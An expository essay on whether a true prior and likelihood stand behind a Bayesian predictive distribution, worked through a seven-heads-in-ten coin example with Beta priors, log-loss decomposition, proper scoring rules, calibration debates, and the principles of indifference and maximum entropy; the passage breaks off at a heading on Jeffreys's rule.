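# Objective Bayes and the assumption of a true prior and likelihood behind a predictive distribution

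## Prior, likelihood and predictive distribution, and the claim that true ones exist

Bayesian inference is a method of learning from data that uses probabilities to describe uncertainty about hypotheses as well as events. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the hypotheses before seeing these data, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under a given hypothesis. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the distribution over the hypotheses given the data. To forecast something not yet observed, a Bayesian averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighting each hypothesis by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution.

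Two people with the same data and different priors will usually arrive at different predictive distributions. Some writers in statistics, cognitive science and machine learning nevertheless treat one such distribution as the correct one, which an approximation may or may not match. This seems to require a true prior and a true likelihood. Subjective Bayesians have little use for the idea, since they hold that a prior expresses a person's degrees of belief and need only be coherent, meaning consistent with that person's other probabilities. Objective Bayesians hold that something beyond coherence fixes the prior, or at least narrowly limits it.

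### Three forecasts for one coin

Suppose someone flips a coin ten times, gets seven heads, and wants to know the probability of heads on the next flip. A Bayesian first needs a model, which gives the probability of each possible set of data under each hypothesis. The usual model for a coin treats the flips as independent, with the same unknown chance of heads θ each time. For a particular sequence of seven heads and three tails, the likelihood is θ⁷(1 − θ)³. This is about 0.0022 at θ = 0.7 and about 0.0010 at θ = 0.5, so the flips favour the biased coin over the fair one by a factor of a little more than two.

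For the prior, statisticians often turn to the Beta family. The distribution Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1), where a and b are positive numbers. Multiplying this density by the likelihood only changes the exponents:

θ^(a−1) (1 − θ)^(b−1) × θ⁷(1 − θ)³ = θ^(a+6) (1 − θ)^(b+2)

The posterior is therefore Beta(a + 7, b + 3). For a single flip, averaging the forecasts of all the hypotheses means taking the posterior mean of θ:

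P(heads next | 7 heads in 10) = ∫ θ p(θ | data) dθ = (a + 7) / (a + b + 10)

In this formula a and b behave like heads and tails that somebody counted before the experiment began.

Bayes and Laplace used the uniform prior Beta(1,1), which weights all values of θ equally and gives a forecast of 8/12, or 0.667. The physicist Harold Jeffreys derived Beta(1/2,1/2) from a rule that gives equivalent priors however one expresses the parameter. It puts slightly more weight near 0 and 1 and gives 7.5/11, or 0.682. Someone who has handled many ordinary coins might prefer Beta(50,50), which puts about 95% of its weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The forecast is then 57/110, or 0.518, because the prior counts as much as a hundred flips and the data contain only ten. *The Bayesian Sampler*, a paper on human probability judgements, calls the choice of a generic Beta prior contentious. It also lists Haldane's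 prior, which approaches Beta(0,0) and would bring the forecast to the raw frequency of 0.7.

We can compare the errors of these forecasts using log loss, the penalty −log q(y), where y is the outcome and q(y) is its forecast probability. With natural logarithms, heads on the eleventh flip would give a penalty of 0.405 for the uniform-prior forecast and 0.657 for the Beta(50,50) forecast, while tails would give 1.099 and 0.730. *Discussion of “Objective Priors”* (2011) describes the logarithmic rule as the unique local proper scoring rule. "Local" means that the penalty depends only on the forecast probability of the actual outcome, and "proper" means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe.

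One flip is a matter of luck, so the more useful quantity is an expectation. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with a distribution q when outcomes follow another distribution p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ], summed over the possible outcomes y

This extra loss is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The table gives it for coins whose actual chance of heads is 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7.

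| Prior | Posterior | Forecast of heads | Extra loss if the chance is 0.5 | If it is 0.6 | If it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | Beta(8,4) | 0.667 | 0.0589 | 0.0097 | 0.0025 |
| Beta(1/2,1/2) | Beta(7.5,3.5) | 0.682 | 0.0709 | 0.0148 | 0.0008 |
| Beta(50,50) | Beta(57,53) | 0.518 | 0.0007 | 0.0135 | 0.0684 |

Each prior does best on one of the coins. For a coin whose chance of heads is 0.6, none of the three forecasts seems right, because a forecast of 0.6 would have no extra loss. *Approximate Bayesian Forecasting* (2017) assumes a single true parameter value, θ₀, and defines the "true conditional predictive distribution" as the forecast that the model makes at θ₀. It distinguishes this from the posterior predictive, which averages over all values of θ. But only someone who already knows the coin's chance of heads can use θ₀ to make a forecast. Someone who has seen only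 ten flips needs to know what forecast those flips support, and they can't work that out from the fact that the best forecast equals the unknown θ₀.

More flips would narrow down θ₀, but they would not show that a particular forecast, such as 0.667, was the right one to make after the first ten flips. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues similarly in *Probability is Subjectively Objective* that a lottery ticket either wins or loses, and nobody ever sees that a particular probability was exactly the right one to assign. One could reply that the experiment can be repeated a hundred times. He answers that people can also be uncertain about the ten trillionth decimal digit of pi, for which there is no long run of trials.

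### The claim under study

The claim is that there is a true joint distribution over parameters and data, and hence a true prior, a true likelihood, a true posterior and a true predictive distribution, whether or not anyone knows them. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, x for the data already observed, y for the data to come, and a star for "true":

p\*(θ, x, y) = p\*(θ) p\*(x | θ) p\*(y | θ, x)

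The factor p\*(θ) is the true prior and p\*(x | θ) the true likelihood. The rest follows by the ordinary rules of probability:

p\*(θ | x) = p\*(θ) p\*(x | θ) / p\*(x)

p\*(y | x) = ∫ p\*(y | θ, x) p\*(θ | x) dθ

If the starred joint distribution exists, there is exactly one correct forecast for anyone who has seen only x (leaving aside data to which the distribution gives probability zero), and no other forecast has a lower log loss on average.

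The claim is clearly correct in some situations. A large box might hold coins whose chances of heads follow a Beta(50,50) distribution. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it ten times and gets seven heads. For a person who knows the box and the ten flips, the right probability of heads on the next flip is 0.518. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 51.8% of the draws that gave seven heads in ten flips would give heads on the next. The claim is contentious when there is no such box, as with a single odd-looking coin found in the street or a physical constant that has only ever had one value.

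It is also stronger than the common assumption in statistics and machine learning that observations come from some data-generating distribution. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) follows common practice in assuming that the examples in a dataset are independent draws from one joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Training then reduces a divergence between this target distribution and the one the model has learned. The target has the density p(y | x) p(x), where x now stands for an input and y for its output, and the learned distribution has the density p(y | x, θ) p(x). The parameters θ occur only in the learned distribution, so the existence of a true data-generating distribution does not imply a true distribution over θ. Similarly, the street coin may really have a 0.6 chance of heads, but that fact alone does not spread probability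 over other values. A prior derived from the facts about that single coin would put all its weight on 0.6, which would make the ten flips irrelevant.

Other recent papers make stronger claims about true probabilities, though again these are probabilities of events. *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* (2024) sets up a game in which Nature forecasts with the true objective probabilities, "if any", and the machine forecasts with its own subjective ones. Its central theorem is that if a machine learns the true probabilities, then with true probability one its forecasts are calibrated, meaning that they match the frequencies in the data it collects. *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI* (2026) defines the true probability of the next event as its probability conditional on every true fact up to the present, including facts that the machine does not know. For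 a coin, these facts would include its weight and the force of the thumb, and if those settle how it lands, the true probability of heads is 0 or 1. The starred predictive distribution above conditions only on the data in hand. To get from probabilities given all the facts to probabilities given ten flips, one has to average over the facts that the flips leave open, and that average needs a distribution over those facts, which again requires a prior.

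Many Bayesians do not claim that a true prior and likelihood exist. *Bayesian Inference* (2010) stresses that taking the Bayesian perspective does not mean asserting that the model or the prior is true. The perspective offers an "inferential machine" that has strong optimality properties under the right model and that statisticians can also evaluate under other models. *Posterior Convergence of Nonparametric Binary and Poisson Regression Under Possible Misspecifications* (2020) says that classical Bayesians should believe in a true model, while subjective Bayesians need not and think only about the predictive distribution of future observations. On this description, even classical Bayesians are not committed to a true prior.

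The full claim is more common in cognitive science. In *What Are the “True” Statistics of the Environment?* (2017), Feldman describes a widespread assumption in the field that inference is optimal when an observer's priors match the true priors in the world. People often credit this idea to the Bayesian tradition, but Feldman argues that a true prior plays no role in traditional Bayesian philosophy, which treats probability as a measure of belief.

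### What a "true prior" could be

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase itself, which can mean at least three things:

- A true prior can be the prior that reason requires, the one distribution that anyone with a given body of information ought to hold.
- It can be a frequency in the world, such as the proportion of coins in the box that have each chance of heads.
- It can be an agreed default, a distribution that a scientific community adopts as its common standard for use when nobody has a better one.

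Many self-described objective Bayesians claim only that their prior is a default. Calling a default prior "true" stretches the word, since it is correct roughly in the way that the metre is the correct unit of length, by convention.

In 1931 Jeffreys wrote that a proposition has one and only one probability on given data, and that anyone who assigns a different one "is simply wrong". By 1955 he allowed that there might be many equally good methods of choosing a prior, and that scientists could then choose one by international agreement, as they had with units of measurement. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, trace this change and find a similar one among statisticians generally. Statisticians had once tried hard to prove that one prior or another was the formal expression of ignorance. By the 1990s they rarely claimed this, and treated priors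 chosen by rule more like the default option in a computer package.

In *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (2004), James Berger, a leading defender of objective Bayes, finds no agreement on its definition or even its goal. He describes four positions. The first and most ambitious, which he associates with Jeffreys and the physicist Edwin Jaynes, seeks a completely coherent objective method for learning from data, and Berger thinks it unattainable. The second seeks the best way to communicate uncertainty in one well-defined scenario, without promising coherence across scenarios, and he thinks this is often attainable. The third treats objective priors as a convention, which he considers the best one can hope for in many problems, including most comparisons between models. The fourth and weakest regards the whole approach as a collection of ad hoc but useful methods. Berger concedes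 that no analysis is truly objective, since the choice of model is subjective and usually affects the answer more than the prior does. He keeps the label partly because alternatives such as "default" or "reference" carry less weight outside statistics.

Kass (2006) wishes people would avoid the name "objective Bayes". He considers subjectivism the proper foundation but is content to use default priors. In a scientific context, he would be reluctant to report a posterior probability unless the likelihood dominated every relevant prior. Ten coin flips do not meet that standard if Beta(50,50) is among the relevant priors.

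Jaynes is the clearest example of someone who wanted more than a convention. According to Yudkowsky, he held that probability is in the mind and that each state of partial information has only one correct prior. On this view, a true prior depends on what a person knows, so two people with different information can have different priors that are both correct.

José-Miguel Bernardo, who originated the "reference priors" that Berger favours, makes a much weaker claim. In *Reference Analysis* (2005) he calls his method objective only in the sense that its results depend solely on the assumed model and the observed data. He was blunter in *Non-informative priors do not exist* (1997), a published dialogue in which he interprets probability as personal belief, says that he would not always bet according to the posteriors his methods produce, and warns against treating any "non-subjective" prior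 as a probability distribution.

Bernardo reports that statisticians widely regard Beta(1/2,1/2) as the appropriate non-subjective prior for a fixed number of flips, which would make 0.682 the agreed forecast for the coin. But he recommends a different prior for an experiment that continues until it reaches a set number of successes. If the experimenter had planned to stop at the seventh head and reached it on the tenth flip, the recommended prior would be proportional to θ^(−1) (1 − θ)^(−1/2) and the forecast would be 7/10.5, or 0.667. The coin, the flips and, up to a constant factor, the likelihood are the same in both cases. Only the experimenter's plan for when to stop differs, so it is hard to interpret the default prior as a fact about the coin.

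## Why a true prior and likelihood would single out one predictive distribution

Disputes about default priors matter to forecasters only if some predictive distributions are better than others. A theorem about log loss shows that if a true joint distribution p\* existed, one would be better than all the others. A forecaster chooses a rule that turns any data x into a distribution q(y | x) for the outcome y. The forecaster chooses the rule before seeing the data, so the natural measure of the rule is its log loss averaged over x and y under p\*.

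### The decomposition of log loss

Call this average L(q). Under p\*, the data x arrive with probability p\*(x), and the outcome y then follows with probability p\*(y | x). The average loss is therefore

L(q) = Σ p\*(x) Σ p\*(y | x) [ −log q(y | x) ]

where the outer sum runs over data sets and the inner sum over outcomes. The penalty in square brackets can be split in two:

−log q(y | x) = −log p\*(y | x) + log [ p\*(y | x) / q(y | x) ]

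Substituting this into the average gives

L(q) = H\*(y | x) + Σ p\*(x) D( p\*(· | x) ‖ q(· | x) )

The term H\*(y | x) is the conditional entropy of y given x, which is the average log loss of forecasting with p\* itself. It does not depend on q, so the choice of forecasting rule affects only the other term, the average KL divergence from the true posterior predictive to the forecast.

It remains to show that a KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number t, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(y)/p(y) gives

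−D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [ q(y) / p(y) ] ≤ Σ p(y) [ q(y)/p(y) − 1 ] = Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) ≤ 0

with the sums over outcomes to which p gives a positive probability. Equality requires q = p. So the average loss is lowest when q(y | x) equals p\*(y | x) for every data set of positive probability, and only then. For continuous quantities integrals replace the sums, and the argument still works if the entropy is finite.

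The parameter θ does not appear in this proof. A true prior and a true likelihood matter only because averaging over θ turns them into a joint distribution of x and y, and the proof would hold however that distribution was obtained.

Suppose now that the box of Beta(50,50) coins is the output of a mint. After seven heads in ten flips, a forecaster with a uniform prior says 0.667 where the true predictive probability is 0.518, at an expected extra cost of

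0.518 log (0.518/0.667) + 0.482 log (0.482/0.333) = −0.131 + 0.178 = 0.047

The total expected loss is 0.739 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Of this, 0.692 nats is entropy, which nobody with the same information could avoid.

The theorem also averages over all possible counts of heads, including those that did not occur. After five heads in ten flips, both rules forecast 0.5, so the uniform prior has no excess loss. After ten heads, it gives 0.917 while the true predictive gives 0.545, so its excess loss is 0.49 nats, but this mint's coins produce ten heads only about once in 700 experiments. Averaged over all eleven possible counts, the excess loss is 0.035 nats. A rule that ignored the flips and always forecast 0.5 would have an average excess loss of only 0.0005 nats, because the mint's coins are so alike that ten flips reveal little about any one of them.

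### Which scoring rules give the same result

The argument needs a strictly proper scoring rule, but not log loss in particular. A proper rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution minimises its expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, present a theorem that a rule is strictly proper if and only if, for every pair of random variables, the true conditional distribution of one given the other is the unique best forecast. Taking the data as the conditioning variable gives the result above. The decomposition generalises too, since the expected penalty under any proper rule splits into a generalised entropy and a divergence.

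The Brier score, (q − y)² with y equal to 1 for heads and 0 for tails, is strictly proper, and its divergence is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability. For the mint's coin, the forecast of 0.667 has a divergence of 0.022. For numerical outcomes such as temperatures, meteorologists often use the continuous ranked probability score, which is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows how to construct a strictly proper rule from any strictly convex function on the set of forecasts.

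Log loss has a claim to special status because it is the only local proper scoring rule when there are more than two possible outcomes (*Minimum scoring rule inference*, 2014). With a coin, the probability of heads fixes the probability of tails, so the Brier score is also local.

Other scoring rules can favor a different forecast or fail to single one out. If the penalty were the absolute error |y − q|, the expected penalty for the mint's coin would be 0.518 − 0.036q, so the best forecast would be certainty of heads. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which meteorologists use to compare a forecast with a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. A rule that only checks whether the forecast was on the right side of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper. It gives 0.518 and 0.667 the same penalty, and someone who only needs to call heads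 or tails has no reason to prefer one to the other.

The true predictive distribution is the best forecast under every strictly proper scoring rule, but the rules can differ in how heavily they penalize other forecasts. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two such rules may rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Using the raw frequency of heads as the forecast shows how large the difference in penalties can be. After ten heads, this forecast gives tails a probability of zero, and if tails then comes up, the log loss is infinite. This can happen with the mint's coins, so the average log loss is infinite too. Under the Brier score, the average extra loss is only 0.0225, compared with 0.015 for the uniform prior. The measured error of a forecast therefore depends on the scoring rule chosen.

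### Three candidate targets

Suppose the coin from the mint happens to have a 0.6 chance of heads, and the forecaster still has a uniform prior. After seven heads in ten tosses, someone might call any of three different numbers the right forecast.

| Candidate target | Forecast of heads | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's own chance of heads | 0.600 | The physical coin |
| The true posterior predictive | 0.518 | The mint and the ten flips |
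| The forecaster's own posterior predictive | 0.667 | The forecaster's prior and model, and the ten flips |

Bolik and Hofmann (2024), in *Optimality of Right-Invariant Priors*, show how the first two are related. They suppose that the unknown true parameter value, θ\*, comes from a prior, and average the KL divergence from the model's forecast at θ\* over both that prior and the data. The posterior predictive has the smallest average divergence.

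*Variational Prediction* (2023) traces this result to Aitchison (1975) and describes the posterior predictive as optimal in average KL divergence "from the true distribution". *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) also starts from a true density. In this literature, the true distribution is the one at θ\*, and the average is over a prior that may or may not be true. Readers can easily mistake the result for a proof that the posterior predictive is the true distribution.

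In the mint, the coin's chance and the true predictive are both true conditional probabilities, but they condition on different things, so the loss can be divided into parts. Among all the mint's coins that give seven heads in ten, someone who knew each coin's chance would have an average log loss of 0.688 on the next flip. Not knowing the chance adds 0.0045, and using the uniform prior instead of the true one adds about ten times as much, 0.047, for a total of 0.739.

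A forecast can be conditioned on still more information. Gneiting and Raftery note that the optimal forecast in a skill score typically assigns probability 1 to the event that then occurs. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, holds that a subjective forecast of rain is usually better regarded as an estimate of whether it will rain than of some objective probability of rain. So which forecast is best depends on the information the forecaster is allowed to use.

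The false prior can also give a better forecast for a single coin. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.6, the false prior's forecast of 0.667 has a slightly lower expected log loss than the true predictive of 0.518, as the earlier table shows. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the average over coins. The forecast of 0.667 has the lower expected log loss whenever the coin's chance of heads exceeds 0.594, which is true of about 5.5% of the mint's coins that give seven heads in ten.

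More flips of the same coin would not settle which prior was true. Suppose somebody flipped it enough times to be sure that its chance of heads was 0.6, and then asked whether it came from this mint or from one whose coins have uniformly distributed chances. The density at 0.6 is about 1.08 under this mint's Beta(50,50) distribution and 1 under the uniform distribution, so even knowing the coin's chance exactly would provide almost no evidence about which mint made it.

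In *Discussion of “Objective Priors”*, Trevor Sweeting makes a related distinction between measuring a prior's extra loss against the forecast at a fixed true parameter value and measuring it against the predictive distribution from a different prior. He thinks the second comparison is usually more appropriate, since the serious alternatives to a prior are other priors for the same model. If somebody has elicited a prior from an expert, this criterion leads back to that prior, which he does not require to be true.

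### The subjectivist reading of the theorem

A subjectivist can accept every step of the proof and deny that it supports the existence of a true prior. The proof uses only one property of p\*, namely that it is a joint probability distribution over x and y. A coherent person's beliefs have that property too. If p_F stands for the forecaster's own joint distribution, the same algebra gives

L_F(q) = H_F(y | x) + Σ p_F(x) D( p_F(· | x) ‖ q(· | x) )

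where L_F is the loss that the forecaster expects. The unique minimum is now at the forecaster's own posterior predictive. *Better together?* (2017) states the point in this general form: for any distribution over the parameters, the forecast that is optimal by that distribution under log loss is its own predictive distribution.

Two people can therefore each be right that their own forecast is the best one by their own beliefs. After seven heads in ten flips, the person with the Beta(50,50) prior forecasts heads with probability 0.518 and expects the other person's forecast of 0.667 to have a loss 0.047 nats higher. The person with the uniform prior forecasts 0.667 and expects the forecast of 0.518 to have a loss 0.045 nats higher. They agree about the theorem, the flips and the likelihood, but the theorem doesn't require either of them to change their forecast.

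Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, accordingly call Bayes optimality a subjective notion. It assumes that the forecaster's beliefs represent their best knowledge, and it implies "nothing at all about how well our beliefs match reality". The theory of scoring rules can likewise be applied to either beliefs or reality. Waghmare and Ziegel first state the inequality that defines a proper scoring rule with a forecaster's belief in the place of the true distribution, and later with the distribution of the data in that place. On the first interpretation, "honesty is the best policy", as *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) puts it, because forecasters expect no better score from reporting something other than their beliefs.

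The subjectivist can also explain why people say that an approximation matches or misses a target. A posterior predictive is often too hard to compute exactly, and a forecaster who approximates it can ask how far the result is from what their own prior and model imply. Such an error can exist without a true prior. Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the same decomposition for neural networks and call the target the "true" posterior predictive, although the designers chose its prior.

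This account also allows for doubts about the prior. Someone who thinks the coin is equally likely to have come from the Beta(50,50) mint or the uniform one can treat the mint as another unknown. Seven heads in ten has a probability of 0.120 under the Beta(50,50) prior and 0.091 under the uniform, so the weight on the Beta(50,50) mint rises from 0.5 to 0.57, and the forecast becomes 0.582. This is the person's posterior predictive, averaged over their uncertainty about the mint. An objectivist might ask whether equal weights on the two mints were correct. The subjectivist will answer that the weights honestly reported what the person believed, and that no further question remains.

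This reply shows that we can't infer a true prior from the fact that each forecaster has a best forecast, and that the forecast depends heavily on the starting assumptions. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a forum post about the limits of Bayesian inference, says that a prior and a model together determine the best decision rule, but people who can choose among a million models can still reach a million conclusions. A commenter replies that "there is only one consistent assignment of probabilities" given what a person knew and saw. That is correct if what the person knew includes a complete prior. Otherwise, both of the forecasters above have consistent assignments, and the commenter needs another principle to choose between them.

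### What a true distribution would add

Under the subjectivist reading alone, each forecaster expects to beat the other, and there is no independent standard for comparing them. A true joint distribution would provide one. If the mint really produces coins whose biases follow a Beta(50,50) distribution, then after seven heads in ten tosses, the uniform prior has an expected excess log loss of 0.047 nats on the next toss and the Beta(50,50) prior has none, whatever either forecaster believes.

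People could use this standard without knowing p\*. Both rules have the same entropy term, so it cancels when one subtracts their average losses:

L(q₁) − L(q₂) = average D(p\* ‖ q₁) − average D(p\* ‖ q₂)

The difference between two forecasters' average scores on real outcomes therefore estimates how much closer one of them is to the true predictive distribution. On a single flip, the forecast of 0.667 scores 0.252 more than its rival if the coin lands heads and 0.368 less if it lands tails. Its average disadvantage of 0.047 is small compared with this spread, so it would take around 175 different coins from the mint, each with seven heads in its first ten flips, for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. The comparison also requires a steady supply of coins from one source, and that supply is what makes it reasonable to speak of a true prior here.

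A true distribution would also make it meaningful to call a coherent forecaster wrong. Joseph Kadane, commenting on Dawid's paper, imagines someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered one. This person is coherent and believes that no other forecast could be better. Almost everyone else would want to say that this person was mistaken, even before any of the forecasts had failed.

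Calibration, the match between forecasts and frequencies, can express this without true probabilities. Dawid values the criterion partly because it avoids the question of the "true" probability of rain on a given day. But he proves that coherent forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run, on any selection of days they could make without looking ahead. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) confirms that a coherent Bayesian with such feedback always expects to be calibrated, while one without it expects this only under further conditions.

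Dawid finds this troubling, because real forecasters are rarely so well calibrated and no sensible one would be certain of it. On his analysis, forecasters who notice that they are miscalibrated and adjust their probabilities are incoherent. He wondered whether some coherent distribution might correct itself, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. Dawid concludes that subjectivists should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would the output of a statistical system, and replace them when they fail.

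Subjectivists have resisted this conclusion. Kadane objects that no finite run of days can contradict a claim about an infinite limit, and that nobody could write down in advance how they would respond to every possible future discovery, as Dawid's set-up requires. *The calibration question* (1984) makes the stronger claim that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any one event, and proposes a definition of calibration under which every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated. This definition removes the conflict, but it has the serious drawback that the person who expects rain on odd-numbered days would also count as well calibrated.

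Ordinary calibration is a weaker standard than closeness to a true predictive distribution. If a mint's coins had uniformly distributed chances of heads, a forecaster who always said 0.5 would be calibrated, because half of all flips would land heads. But after ten flips of each coin, this forecaster's average log score on the next flip would be 0.155 nats worse than that of someone who used the earlier flips and the uniform prior.

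Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, argues that a Bayesian needs to be both coherent and calibrated, because strong prior information can be coherent but badly inaccurate. His example is a Scottish trial of 311 patients in which a clot-dissolving drug reduced deaths after heart attacks by 49%. In 1992 Pocock and Spiegelhalter combined that result with a prior based on similar drugs, whose effects had mostly been smaller, and predicted that later research would find a reduction of about 27%. A meta-analysis in 2000 estimated the reduction at about 17%.

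The informative prior clearly helped, but one success does not show that it was true, just as one coin with a chance of 0.6 does not show that the uniform prior is true. Draper himself calls the underlying data-generating mechanism a "usual and often useful fiction". Calling 27% the correct prediction on the evidence available in 1992, and not just a better one than 49%, would require either a real distribution from which the effects of such drugs are drawn or a rule of reasoning that fixed the prior.

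## Priors fixed by rules of reasoning

Objective Bayesians propose that a rule of reasoning can determine the prior when, as with a single coin found in the street, there is no mint whose output could serve as one. The rule takes what a person knows and returns the prior that person ought to hold. If there were one right rule, and it always returned a single prior, there would be one correct forecast for the street coin after seven heads in ten flips.

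### What objective Bayesians claim for their priors

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) sought a single correct prior by requiring that people with the same prior information assign the same prior probabilities. He thought priors that merely record personal opinion had "no place in applied statistics". For him, the correct prior describes what somebody knows "rather than anything which could be measured in an experiment", and it is objective because it does not depend on the user's personality. On this view, a person who has never heard of the mint can hold the correct prior and still forecast its coins badly.

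Some philosophers have defended similar views. Lopez-Wild, in *Testing for Priors*, lists Jaynes and Jon Williamson among those who think that rationality demands more of a prior than coherence. Williamson holds that degrees of belief should be probabilities, should agree with what the evidence establishes about physical chances, and should otherwise be as even as possible across the basic possibilities. Under these norms, someone who knows the mint's records must adopt the Beta(50,50) prior, and only someone without such evidence should spread belief evenly. The norms apply to belief and do not imply that chances in the world are evenly spread.

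In *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, Berger, Bernardo and Sun consider attempts to define objectivity formally "generally misguided", because "there is no unambiguous objectivity". They instead look for priors that statisticians can agree to adopt because they add little information to the data and perform well in repeated use. For example, 95% intervals should contain the true value in about 95% of experiments.

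Berger reports a test of Jeffreys's priors on a medical problem, estimating the chance that a patient with a positive result has the disease. The 95% intervals missed the true value between 2.2% and 2.9% of the time on each side, close to the ideal 2.5%. With a standard log-odds method, the miss rate on each side ranged from 0.03% to 4.4%. The simulations held the true values constant, so the accuracy of the Jeffreys intervals did not depend on a true prior.

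### Indifference

The oldest rule is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. It works well for the faces of an ordinary die. For a continuous quantity such as a coin's chance of heads, people must first choose a scale on which to spread the probability evenly.

A uniform prior on θ gives a probability of 0.5 that θ is below 0.5. But someone could just as well describe the coin by θ², the chance that two flips both land heads. Since θ is below 0.5 exactly when θ² is below 0.25, a uniform prior on θ² gives the same event a probability of only 0.25. Both people claim to know nothing about the coin, and they disagree by a factor of two about whether it favours tails. Their forecasts differ too, as do those from other scales:

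| Quantity with a uniform prior | Equivalent prior on θ | Forecast after 7 heads in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Beta(1,1) | 0.667 |
| θ² | Beta(2,1) | 0.692 |
| arcsin √θ | Beta(1/2,1/2) | 0.682 |
| log [θ/(1 − θ)], the log-odds | proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)] | 0.700 |

Berger and colleagues compare the first and third of these scales for five successes in 30 trials and get estimates of 0.188 and 0.177. The difference is negligible beside a standard error of about 0.07, but they find it unappealing that an arbitrary choice affects the estimate at all. Laplace sensibly recommended the scale on which the different values are equally likely, but identifying that scale requires already having a prior.

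Bayes avoided the problem by applying indifference to the data. He argued that every possible number of heads should be equally probable, so in ten flips each count from 0 to 10 has probability 1/11, and showed that the uniform prior on θ has this property. Relabelling the parameter does not affect the counts. But someone could apply indifference to the 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips. The flips are then independent, each with a 0.5 chance of heads, so the forecast would stay at 0.5 after seven heads, and even after a thousand heads in a row.

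### Maximum entropy

Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy extends the principle of indifference to cases where people have some information. Among all distributions that agree with the information, it selects the one with the largest entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. In Jaynes's best-known example, a die has averaged 4.5 over a very large number of throws, rather than the 3.5 expected of a fair die, and the problem is to assign a probability to each face.

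The task is to maximise H subject to Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ i pᵢ = 4.5. With a multiplier for each constraint, this means setting the derivative of

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + α Σ pᵢ + λ Σ i pᵢ

to zero for each pᵢ. The result is −log pᵢ − 1 + α + λi = 0, so pᵢ is proportional to e^(λi). The average comes to 4.5 when λ is about 0.371, which makes each face about 1.45 times as probable as the face before it.

Jaynes justifies the maximum-entropy principle partly by counting. The number of sequences of M throws of a die that produce a given set of frequencies grows roughly as e^(MH), where H is the entropy of those frequencies. In 1,000 throws, lowering the entropy by 0.01 therefore reduces the number of possible sequences by a factor of about 22,000. He concedes that this does not prove that a real die will show the maximum-entropy frequencies, because unnoticed physical constraints may affect the throws. In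 his account, this happened in physics around 1900, when classical statistical mechanics, which he treats as an application of maximum entropy, gave wrong heat capacities because it lacked the constraint that energy comes in discrete levels. Jaynes therefore thought the principle was most useful when its predictions failed, since the failure could reveal an unknown constraint.

A Bayesian could approach the die differently, with a uniform prior over all possible sets of six face probabilities. Conditioning on a very long run that averages 4.5 then gives a different forecast:

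| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Uniform prior over dice | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 0.153 | 0.261 | 0.342 |

The gap here is modest, but its size depends on the prior over dice. Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, also solved Jaynes's problem by Bayesian estimation and reported answers that "depart radically" from maximum entropy. With a short run, even the constraint is doubtful, because an observed average need not equal the expected value of the next observation, as a commenter on the forum post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* points out. After seven heads in ten flips, a uniform prior gives a probability of 0.667 for heads on the next flip, not 0.7.

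Maximum entropy also depends on the choice of scale. If a person applies it to sequences of flips with no constraint, every sequence is equally probable, so no number of flips affects the forecast. To learn from the flips, the person has to apply it to θ instead. For a continuous quantity, Jaynes found that the right expression for entropy is −∫ p(θ) log [p(θ)/m(θ)] dθ, where m is a base measure. Without constraints, the resulting prior is m, so the user must already know which prior represents ignorance.

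Jaynes looked for m by asking which changes to a problem leave it equivalent to the original. For the coin, he imagined a population with many different opinions about the chance of success. New evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, which shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. If the population as a whole is completely ignorant, the distribution of opinions should stay the same after the shift. Only a uniform density on the log-odds scale is unchanged by every such shift. On the θ scale, this density is 1/[θ(1 − θ)], and using it as the prior gives the forecast of 0.7.

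Jaynes thought this prior suited a chemist with a jar of an unknown compound. When one sample dissolves in water, the chemist rightly expects the others to dissolve too, whereas the uniform prior gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance of dissolving. But if the chemist already knows that both results are physically possible, Jaynes recommends the uniform prior. The forecast for the street coin is therefore 0.667 if its finder is sure that it can land both ways, and 0.7 otherwise. Jaynes can say that each forecast is correct for a different state of knowledge, but people can rarely describe their own knowledge this precisely.

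### Jeffreys's rule and the stopping plan

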